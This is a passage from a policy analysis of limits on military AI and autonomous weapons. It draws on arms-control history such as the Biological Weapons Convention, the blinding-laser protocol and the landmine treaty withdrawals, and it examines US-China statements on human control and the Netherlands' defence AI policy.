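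| Limit | What happened | CNAS's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas in the Second World War | The main powers did not use it against each other on the battlefield | "No gas" is a clear rule, and each side feared retaliation |
| Bombing of cities in the same war | Restraint collapsed | The rules allowed some targets but not others |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Restraint collapsed in both world wars | Submarines could not follow the rules in practice |
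| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limited warships until the mid-1930s | Rivals could probably see large ships under construction |
| Germany's saw-backed bayonet in the First World War | Germany withdrew it | Enemy troops reportedly tortured and killed soldiers who carried it |

These explanations come after the fact, and nobody has an independent measure of how horrible a weapon is. Scharre and Lamberth concede that the process isn't always logical. Expanding bullets are banned in war, for example, though police use them routinely. Still, comparing gas with bombing is instructive because the same governments, in the same war, kept the limit on gas but abandoned the one on bombing.

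They think AI as a whole is poorly suited to a ban because it is a general technology like electricity, and "no AI" would be a far less clear rule than "no gas". They are more hopeful about limits on particular uses. For weapons that are still developing, they recommend rules based on what a weapon is intended to do rather than on technical definitions, which go out of date.

Pathways to Action refers to "appropriate" human involvement, which is a weak rule by these standards. What counts as appropriate is a matter of degree, like the rules on bombing, so two armies could both claim to follow the rule while doing very different things. "No weapon may choose a person as its target" would be much clearer, but it would still be hard to verify, and armies would give up more by obeying it.

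### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the depositaries of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Around the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and medicines while its scientists secretly turned plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

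In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of a breach the following year but couldn't prove it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers who mapped the victims found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

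That was 17 years after the treaty took effect. If a round lasts a year, the earlier formula for delayed detection implies that a government would need a discount factor of 0.96 to comply for that long.

The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but without inspectors it had no good way to convince people like him.

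The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical support for Brekelmans's expectation that adversaries will cheat. The treaty was binding and the Soviet Union had helped write it. The technology involved had both civilian and military uses, as AI does. Twice-a-year inspection visits might not have stopped the breach. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating and would expose military and commercial secrets.

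Autonomous weapons would be harder to hide in wartime. The Soviet Union could keep germs in a freezer without ever using them, but a drone has to fly to the enemy, who may recover the wreckage. Ukrainian specialists have already learned a lot about Russian software from such wreckage. In peacetime, however, the prospects for detection look much as they did in 1975.

### The ban on blinding lasers

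By the mid-1990s several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyesight. A Chinese company was advertising a portable one, and the US Army had one that fitted on a rifle. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years. In September 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October governments adopted a treaty protocol against them.

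The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't prohibit developing them, and it doesn't cover accidental blinding by other lasers, such as rangefinders. It also has no inspectors. Even so, no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on any scale since.

CNAS attributes this largely to how little armies had to give up. They may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind soldiers temporarily and put them out of action while they can't see. Cheating would gain armies almost nothing, so there is little need to check compliance.

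Campaigners often cite the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons. The comparison works best where armies have a substitute that is nearly as good. Last-mile guidance is one for much of the front in Ukraine, but an army that relied on it would still score fewer hits, especially under heavy jamming. A ban on autonomous attacks would therefore strain armies more than the laser ban has, and compliance would be no easier to check.

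### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland joined in 2012, despite sharing a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and destroyed around a million mines.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland announced the same intention in April. They argued that the Russian threat had grown and that their armies needed every useful means of defence. All five parliaments approved withdrawal. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

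This is the closest recent case to the one Brekelmans described. Five democracies had accepted a ban on mines that Russia had not, and they dropped it when they thought they might have to fight Russia. Russia had never joined the treaty, so they were responding to a greater likelihood of war, not to a Russian breach. Giving up mines matters far more to a country that expects an invasion than to one that expects peace.

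Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its land border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, so its army probably has less use for mines than Finland's. Norway's government argued that if countries like Norway weakened the stigma on mines, warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use them.

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, doesn't let a state at war leave until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for, and several other members objected. A country that accepts a limit in peacetime may therefore be unable to drop it lawfully in wartime, when the limit is most damaging. Ministers who remember this will be more cautious about a binding treaty on autonomous weapons than about a declaration.

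Finland left the mine treaty but still endorsed Pathways to Action. Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse it, perhaps because they were following Washington, but their own withdrawal from the mine treaty suggests that they had also become warier of limits that Russia doesn't accept.

Finland destroyed its stock of mines and needs time and factories to rebuild it, whereas an army that forbids its drones to choose targets can keep tested software in reserve and install it within days of an enemy's breach. This makes one-sided restraint less dangerous than it was for Finland, but also less reassuring to a rival.

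### What Washington and Beijing have agreed without inspectors

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government can see inside the other's nuclear command system. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that neither needed to, because each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge and the two negotiated only when and how to announce this.

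If so, the harm from accidents, c, is above 2 for this limit, and a government that let software launch nuclear weapons would endanger itself whatever its rival did. The statement shows that two rivals can publicly state a shared limit without any means of checking it, but not that either would keep a limit it wanted to break.

The United States and China had tried to discuss military AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks turned to politics and trade. The two presidents agreed on a new AI dialogue when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place that September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

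Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that month. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

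Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements don't limit anyone's AI and have no verification or enforcement. She regards them as confidence-building measures, meant to stop an accident from becoming a war. They could still be valuable, since a phone call about a malfunctioning drone works even between countries that intend to keep competing.

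US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most ambitious claim after a third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had "nothing to do with competition".

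The first limit would cover every drone strike, while the second would cover only the start of a war or a large operation, which no general would leave to software anyway. Most of the weapons in this dispute would be unaffected by the second limit. China's account doesn't make clear which he meant. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported more than a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

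Two months before Shenzhen, American diplomats helped delete human review of targets from the UN text on autonomous weapons, which fits the narrower version of Bessent's claim better. Whichever version is correct, these talks have shown that the United States and China will discuss human control, which counts against the idea that adversaries can agree on nothing. The talks have not yet produced a limit that would noticeably constrain either army.

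### What naming and punishing violators has achieved

CNAS doubts that confronting violators achieves much, at least in wartime. It concludes that armies hold back in the heat of war because they fear reprisals, not because of international disapproval. The evidence from more recent cases is mixed.

Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had used chlorine and sarin after it joined. The threat of force led Syria to surrender most of a large stockpile, but it didn't end the attacks.

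China's record on hacking is more encouraging for the minister, because it involves a promise with no legal force. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing business secrets, and by the following summer it was preparing sanctions. In September 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not conduct or support such theft for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by groups based in China fell by about 90 per cent in the two years to mid-2016. The decline had started before the promise, so other causes contributed, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word.

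In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russia was increasingly using chemical weapons in Ukraine, including the choking agent chloropicrin, and Brekelmans publicly called for tougher sanctions. Russia denies the charge. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with a clear prohibition and professional inspectors, and Western governments had already sanctioned some of the units involved. If these measures didn't stop Russian commanders from using chemical weapons, a declaration on AI that Russia never endorsed is unlikely to stop them from using autonomous drones.

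Penalties also deter less as they accumulate. Western countries had imposed thousands of sanctions on Russia because of the invasion, so Moscow had little left to lose from a few more. China has more to lose because it trades far more with Europe and America, but a country that sanctions China also hurts its own companies. The F in the formula is therefore small for Russia, and for China it depends on how much harm to their own companies Western governments are willing to accept.

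Breaches would also be hard to prove. An inspector can find chloropicrin in a soil sample, but to show that an autonomous drone broke a rule on human control, an investigator would have to establish that no person chose the target on that flight. Wreckage may show that the drone could choose targets itself, but an army can reply that an operator chose this one.

Rules can still influence countries other than the worst violators. The United States never joined the landmine ban, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. It had other weapons and its own reasons for avoiding mines, but the stigma also made them politically awkward to use. The effect had limits, since the United States sent some to Ukraine in November 2024. A norm on autonomous weapons might similarly make companies less willing to supply them and undecided governments less willing to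 buy them. Brekelmans's case for rules is much stronger if the aim is to influence these companies and governments rather than to change Russian behaviour.

### Whether a non-binding text is enough

Pathways to Action is not legally binding, but this matters less than one might expect. CNAS finds that legal status has had little or no effect on whether limits succeed. States have broken treaties in wartime but kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, through which they restrict exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons. Governments can also impose sanctions without a treaty, as the European Union does against people and companies under its own law.

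Xi's promise on hacking was useful to Washington because it named a specific act, China itself had made it, and American investigators could often trace a break-in to its source. Pathways to Action lacks these advantages against Russia and China because its wording is vague, neither country has endorsed it, and it gives nobody access to military records.

A more precise non-binding text could make breaches easier to identify and answer. For instance, if governments agreed that no weapon may select people as targets in a populated area, a video and some wreckage might be enough for a credible accusation. Allies could prepare sanctions in advance and wouldn't have to argue first about whether anything wrong had happened. Russia might break the rule anyway, but the companies and countries that supply parts for its weapons would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

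As it stands, Pathways to Action is more useful among its endorsers, because a Dutch minister can ask a British or Ukrainian colleague to describe the legal reviews in paragraph 16 and reasonably expect an answer.

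## How the Netherlands pursues development and limits together

The Dutch government decides what its own armed forces buy and how they may use it, though it can't make Russia follow a rule. If development and responsible use "go hand-in-hand", as Brekelmans told Reuters, those decisions should reflect both.

### Money for drones and autonomy

In the January 2026 debate, State Secretary Tuinman said that the defence ministry had set aside €1.2 billion for its industry and innovation strategy. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the strategy covers space, smart materials and several basic technologies as well as AI. A 2025 letter to parliament from the foreign ministry, *Kabinetsreactie AIV-advies op AI (kunstmatige intelligentie) in het buitenland beleid*, lists AI as one of the strategy's five priority areas. Tuinman didn't say how much of the money goes to AI. If the budget covers the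 same five years as the strategy, 2025 to 2029, it averages €240 million a year across all areas.

Tuinman also mentioned €35 million for fundamental research and a €100 million fund for young companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. Much more funding could follow. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen over de Begroting van Defensie (X) en DMF (K)*, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk (2026) told the Senate that the government will spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence from 2035, an extra €19.3 billion a year.

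The Netherlands leads the EU's work on drone capabilities. The ministry also runs competitions for Dutch companies, and in January it had just picked four winners in a competition for defences against drones. Tuinman said such a defence depends 90 per cent on its software and autonomy, because people no longer have time to select the right target and work out its path. He thinks Dutch companies are strongest in mission modules, the equipment a drone carries for a particular task. Much Dutch knowledge of swarms is still in universities and research institutes and has yet to become products.

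The ministry is also trying to buy faster. It makes 94 per cent of its purchases outside the EU's procurement rules, which Tuinman said saves 18 to 22 months on very large projects. He wants to buy faster partly because a drone or its software is out of date after about three weeks. He gave parliament no comparable figures for testing or legal review, so the debate doesn't show whether spending on limits has kept pace.

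In the same debate, Van Duijvenvoorde complained that the EU's AI Act slows down private companies. This is only partly right, because the Act exempts AI made solely for military purposes, though a company that also sells its software to civilian customers has to comply for those sales. In its December 2025 letter, the foreign ministry put more of the blame on Europe's fragmented market, underdeveloped capital market and shortage of digital talent. It wanted simpler rules that still achieve their purpose.

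### American software

The Dutch armed forces use software from Palantir, the American company behind the Maven targeting system. Belhirch asked in the debate who owns the data and analyses, and whether the ministry has an exit strategy. Tuinman answered that the Netherlands owns both and keeps them on its own servers, and that outsiders need the same screening as ministry staff to access them. He denied that the ministry was locked in to Palantir. He called the software an "open standard" that the Dutch can inspect, and said they could keep using it even if the company or the US government stopped the updates.

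This is only partly reassuring, because Tuinman himself estimates that software is out of date in three weeks. Without updates, the ministry's system would still work but would fall further behind every month. The ministry owns the data, so it could move to another supplier, but that would be very hard in the middle of a war.

When senators asked how dependent the Netherlands is on the United States in each field, including AI and data infrastructure, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk replied that the cabinet makes no public statements about this. They gave the same answer to a question about red lines. In its mid-2026 international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the government calls Europe's reliance on non-European suppliers a security risk but considers full independence neither feasible nor desirable. It wants to reduce the riskiest dependencies while keeping access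 to the most advanced models.

Dependence also makes it harder to set limits. The supplier writes the code that determines when a system needs a person's approval, and a customer who can't change that code has to accept the supplier's choice. American diplomats helped delete human review of targets from the UN text in September, so the Netherlands can't assume that American products will meet the rules it wants.

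### A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully

Foreign minister Hoekstra and defence minister Ollongren set out the Dutch position on autonomous weapons in June 2022, in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken en Ministerie van Defensie, 2022). Until then the Netherlands had belonged to a group of states that wanted to clarify existing law but weren't ready to support a ban. Two advisory councils had urged the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons and to regulate partly autonomous ones.

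The ministers said they accepted this advice in full, but their proposed ban had a different scope. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with international law, and to spell out the rules for the rest. They warned that too narrow a definition would make the ban pointless, while one that was too broad could include the Goalkeeper, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the Patriot air defence system. They called partly autonomous weapons indispensable because people react too slowly to stop threats such as hypersonic missiles.

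An army that obeys the law gives up nothing under a ban on weapons it already couldn't lawfully use. The Netherlands can therefore support the ban without facing a prisoner's dilemma. But governments disagree about what the law forbids, and one that thinks it forbids little could accept the ban and keep nearly all its weapons. Lawful systems can also be dangerous. The Patriot air defence system would stay in service under the Dutch proposal, although crews who trusted its software too much shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

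The ministers also wanted the armed forces to be able to study fully autonomous weapons that potential adversaries might use, even if those weapons are unlawful. A defender needs to know how such weapons work, but the research would also teach the Netherlands much of what it would need to build them.

### Legal review and testing

A Dutch committee, the AIRCW, checks new weapons and methods of warfare against international law. It advises the defence minister, who decides whether the armed forces may use them, and it publishes its advice online, leaving out commercial and operational secrets. In the 2022 letter, the ministers promised to explore giving the committee a statutory basis. The Netherlands encourages other countries to set up similar reviews and share the results where they can, but the ministers opposed compulsory full publication. Paragraph 16 of Pathways to Action, on legal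 review, therefore asked for something the Dutch were already doing.

Software is harder to review than a gun because it keeps changing. If a drone's software changes every three weeks, the committee might approve one version and soldiers might end up using one that is ten updates newer. The 2022 letter doesn't explain which updates would need a new review. A new map surely shouldn't need one, but an update that lets the drone choose its own target should, because it changes the part of the weapon that matters most legally.

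Dutch policy looks least finished on testing. In 2022 the ministers said the defence ministry was already developing standards for documenting how an algorithm works and what choices its designers made. Auditors would be able to check algorithms against those standards, and commercial products would also have to meet them. Yet in May 2026, in the answers that the Tweede Kamer published as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the government said it was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use. It promised technical measures to validate a model's results before operational use, such as running the model in a simulation.

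The same answers contain a good example of development and limits going "hand-in-hand". Suitable data for training military AI is scarce, so the ministry is looking for ways to get more, including synthetic data. Better data would make a system more useful to soldiers and less likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The ministry would want it even if nobody had proposed limits on military AI.

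### Where a person decides

Hoekstra and Ollongren declined to define "meaningful human control" because they thought the amount needed depends on the situation. They contrasted a missile approaching a ship on the open sea with a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. Their starting points for regulation included the type of target, how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how well people and machines work together.

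With a Goalkeeper, for example, a person can control the weapon by deciding when to switch it on and where it may fire. The software then selects the incoming missile, which could hit before a person had time to approve each shot. Designers, buyers and trainers influence the result long before the weapon is switched on. Tuinman's point that there is no time to select targets fits this approach, since he was talking about defences against drones.

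Boswijk's promise to keep people "in the loop" fits less well. Taken literally, it would require a person to take part in each decision to fire, which would make the Goalkeeper useless against a fast missile. He may have meant only attacks on people, or he may have been using the phrase loosely, and Dutch soldiers would need to know which. The EU's funding rule is more precise. According to the 2022 letter, the European Defence Fund does not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. That exclusion would not cover the Goalkeeper.

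### A combat aircraft with American AI

There appears to be no public case in which the Dutch government gave up a useful weapon to preserve human control, or loosened control to get one. The closest case is its decision to join the American programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters.

In spring 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question what it would do if the programme's AI didn't meet Dutch or European standards. Boswijk (2026) replied on 7 April that the Americans are developing the software in an open architecture. This lets the Netherlands work with Dutch and European companies and research institutes to write software that meets its own standards.

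That may well be possible, but Boswijk didn't say who would pay for a separate version, or what the air force would do if it were late or performed worse than the American one. His answer also leaves open what the Dutch standards would be, and the ministry would have trouble telling a programmer exactly what to build while it is still investigating how to validate AI.

Boswijk wanted to join now because the European fighter programmes are at an early stage and don't yet offer the same chance to learn. He has a point, because Dutch officers who take part in the tests will be better able to write sensible rules. They may also find it harder to withdraw once the air force has built its plans around the aircraft. For now the government has committed only to testing, research and development. It will face the real choice if it wants to buy the aircraft and the two sets of standards differ.

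### From A Coruña to Nairobi

The new government has continued work on limits. In its AI strategy, it promises to start joint research with like-minded countries, research institutes and companies into what responsible military AI requires. It also says it will examine international initiatives critically for overlap, because there are now many of them and their impact has lagged behind.

In an August speech in Rome, published in full on the central government's website, Rijksoverheid, Boswijk drew on what he had seen in Ukraine to argue for both developing military AI and limiting it. He had visited an underground command post where AI processed live video from drones. The staff estimated that killing a Russian soldier cost them $969 on average. A counter on the wall rose from 140 to 211 during his two-hour visit. He defended Ukraine's use of the technology and said he would welcome robots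 that kept Dutch troops out of trenches, but it troubled him that the screens showed the cost of fighting and not the value of a human life.

Brekelmans called for "clear codes and laws" and wanted to bring AI into the armed forces "without taking away crucial capabilities from our warfighters". That condition leaves open what should happen when a capability is crucial because it removes a person from the decision.

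Boswijk also said that the Netherlands will co-host the next REAIM summit, in Kenya. *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026), published by Kenya's Ministry of Defence in June, gave the dates as 7 and 8 April 2027, but the ministry's October press release gave 14 and 15 April. Kenya has already co-hosted the Seoul summit and held regional meetings for Africa in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 meeting, organised with the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, brought together people from 17 countries, according to the ministry's *CS Defence Opens 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025).

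It is less clear what the Nairobi summit should produce. Harjani (2026) argues in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that its main aim shouldn't be another document for states to endorse. He suggests working groups that write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent forum with companies, or more training through the regional meetings. The United States had three working groups for its own Political Declaration by November 2024, on assurance, accountability and oversight, but their work stopped when the administration changed.

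Working groups would suit the Dutch well. Boswijk wants to move "from principles to workable criteria for our warfighters". A group on testing could be useful even if the United States and China stayed away, because each army benefits from its own tests. But a government may find it harder to hold others to expert guidelines than to a text their ministers have endorsed. Brekelmans's case for rules that adversaries will break depended on having such a text.

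### Four courses for a middle-sized state

A country like the Netherlands could accept limits whatever others do. This is easy to defend for testing and training, which mostly benefit its own soldiers. To defend a rule that a person must choose every target, it would have to rely on ethics and its allies' strength. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk told the Senate that European NATO members and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, while Russia spent $190 billion. A small loss of effectiveness in one Dutch unit therefore wouldn't decide a war. But they also warned that these totals don't show whether NATO can deter an attack, and the soldiers in that unit would still be affected by the loss. Russia would also have no reason to offer anything in exchange for restraint that the Netherlands would exercise anyway.

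It could instead make its limits conditional, and drop them if an adversary didn't keep them. The danger depends largely on preparation. In the earlier example, an army scores 53 hits per 100 drones if a person chooses every target, and 64 if software may choose for drones that lose contact. If the enemy breaks the rule on the first day of a 100-day campaign, an army with tested software in reserve might need 10 days to switch, and would average 62.9 hits, less than 2 per cent below the maximum. An army that first had to write the software and train its crews might need 60 days, and would average 57.4, about 10 per cent below.

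Conditional limits also give the other side a reason to comply, but only if it cares about the threat to drop them. Dutch drones alone would hardly worry Russia. The Netherlands has more influence over China through its chip industry, which the Dutch government calls indispensable to the global AI supply chain. In its strategy, the government plans to explore controls on powerful computing infrastructure with like-minded countries, but it doesn't propose tying chip exports to how anyone uses military AI. Whatever the threat, someone has to establish that the enemy broke the rule, which is very hard with software. A rival may also take the software held in reserve as proof that the Dutch plan to cheat.

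Common standards among allies would avoid much of this, since allies can inspect each other's work more freely. Allies also have a practical reason to agree. British and Dutch marines operate as one force and can take over each other's tasks, but they would no longer be interchangeable in a fight if only British software could choose targets. The Netherlands already supports NATO's principles for responsible AI, and shared standards would give its companies a larger market. But NATO has 32 members, including the United States, and may agree only on principles loose enough for all of them. A smaller European group could set stricter standards but would then have trouble working with American forces, and neither set of standards would restrain Russia.

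The last option is to add nothing to existing law, as some states at the UN prefer. This leaves armies free to adapt, and the law is already demanding, since it requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. But its general rules don't specify how much checking is enough when software proposes a target every few seconds. Boswijk's worry about soldiers getting into trouble over an unclear code is a good argument against relying on existing law alone, although a national manual could solve much of the problem without a treaty.

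Dutch policy combines all four, depending on the limit:

| Limit | Dutch position | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Already standard practice | No |
| Validation before operational use | A promise, with methods still in development | No |
| Human judgement over the use of force | A firm principle, but the degree varies with the situation | Not in principle |
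| A treaty against weapons that nobody can use lawfully | In favour since 2022 | Yes, the leading developers should join |
| Principles and standards for responsible AI | Support for NATO's principles, and joint research | On allies and partners |
| A person's approval for every target | "In the loop", without a precise rule | Unclear |

This is a sensible mix for a country that expects adversaries to cheat. The Netherlands adopts measures that help its own army even if no other country does, but wants others to join it in measures that might weaken its army. The human judgement principle is the exception, because the government treats it as binding whatever Russia does. The government has not specified how much human judgement is required, so it has been able to keep the principle without yet having to find out how much of a disadvantage it would be in combat.

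The Netherlands will face a harder choice if other countries leave the UN talks to write their own treaty, because it will have to decide whether to accept a binding limit that Russia hasn't accepted. In 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren preferred to keep negotiating in those talks, where the great powers were present, and doubted that a treaty without those powers could be effective. Some states and campaigners already wanted to move the negotiations elsewhere, as governments had done with landmines. Since November's decision, countries that stay in the talks will be drafting until 2028 under a consensus rule that lets Russia block the result.
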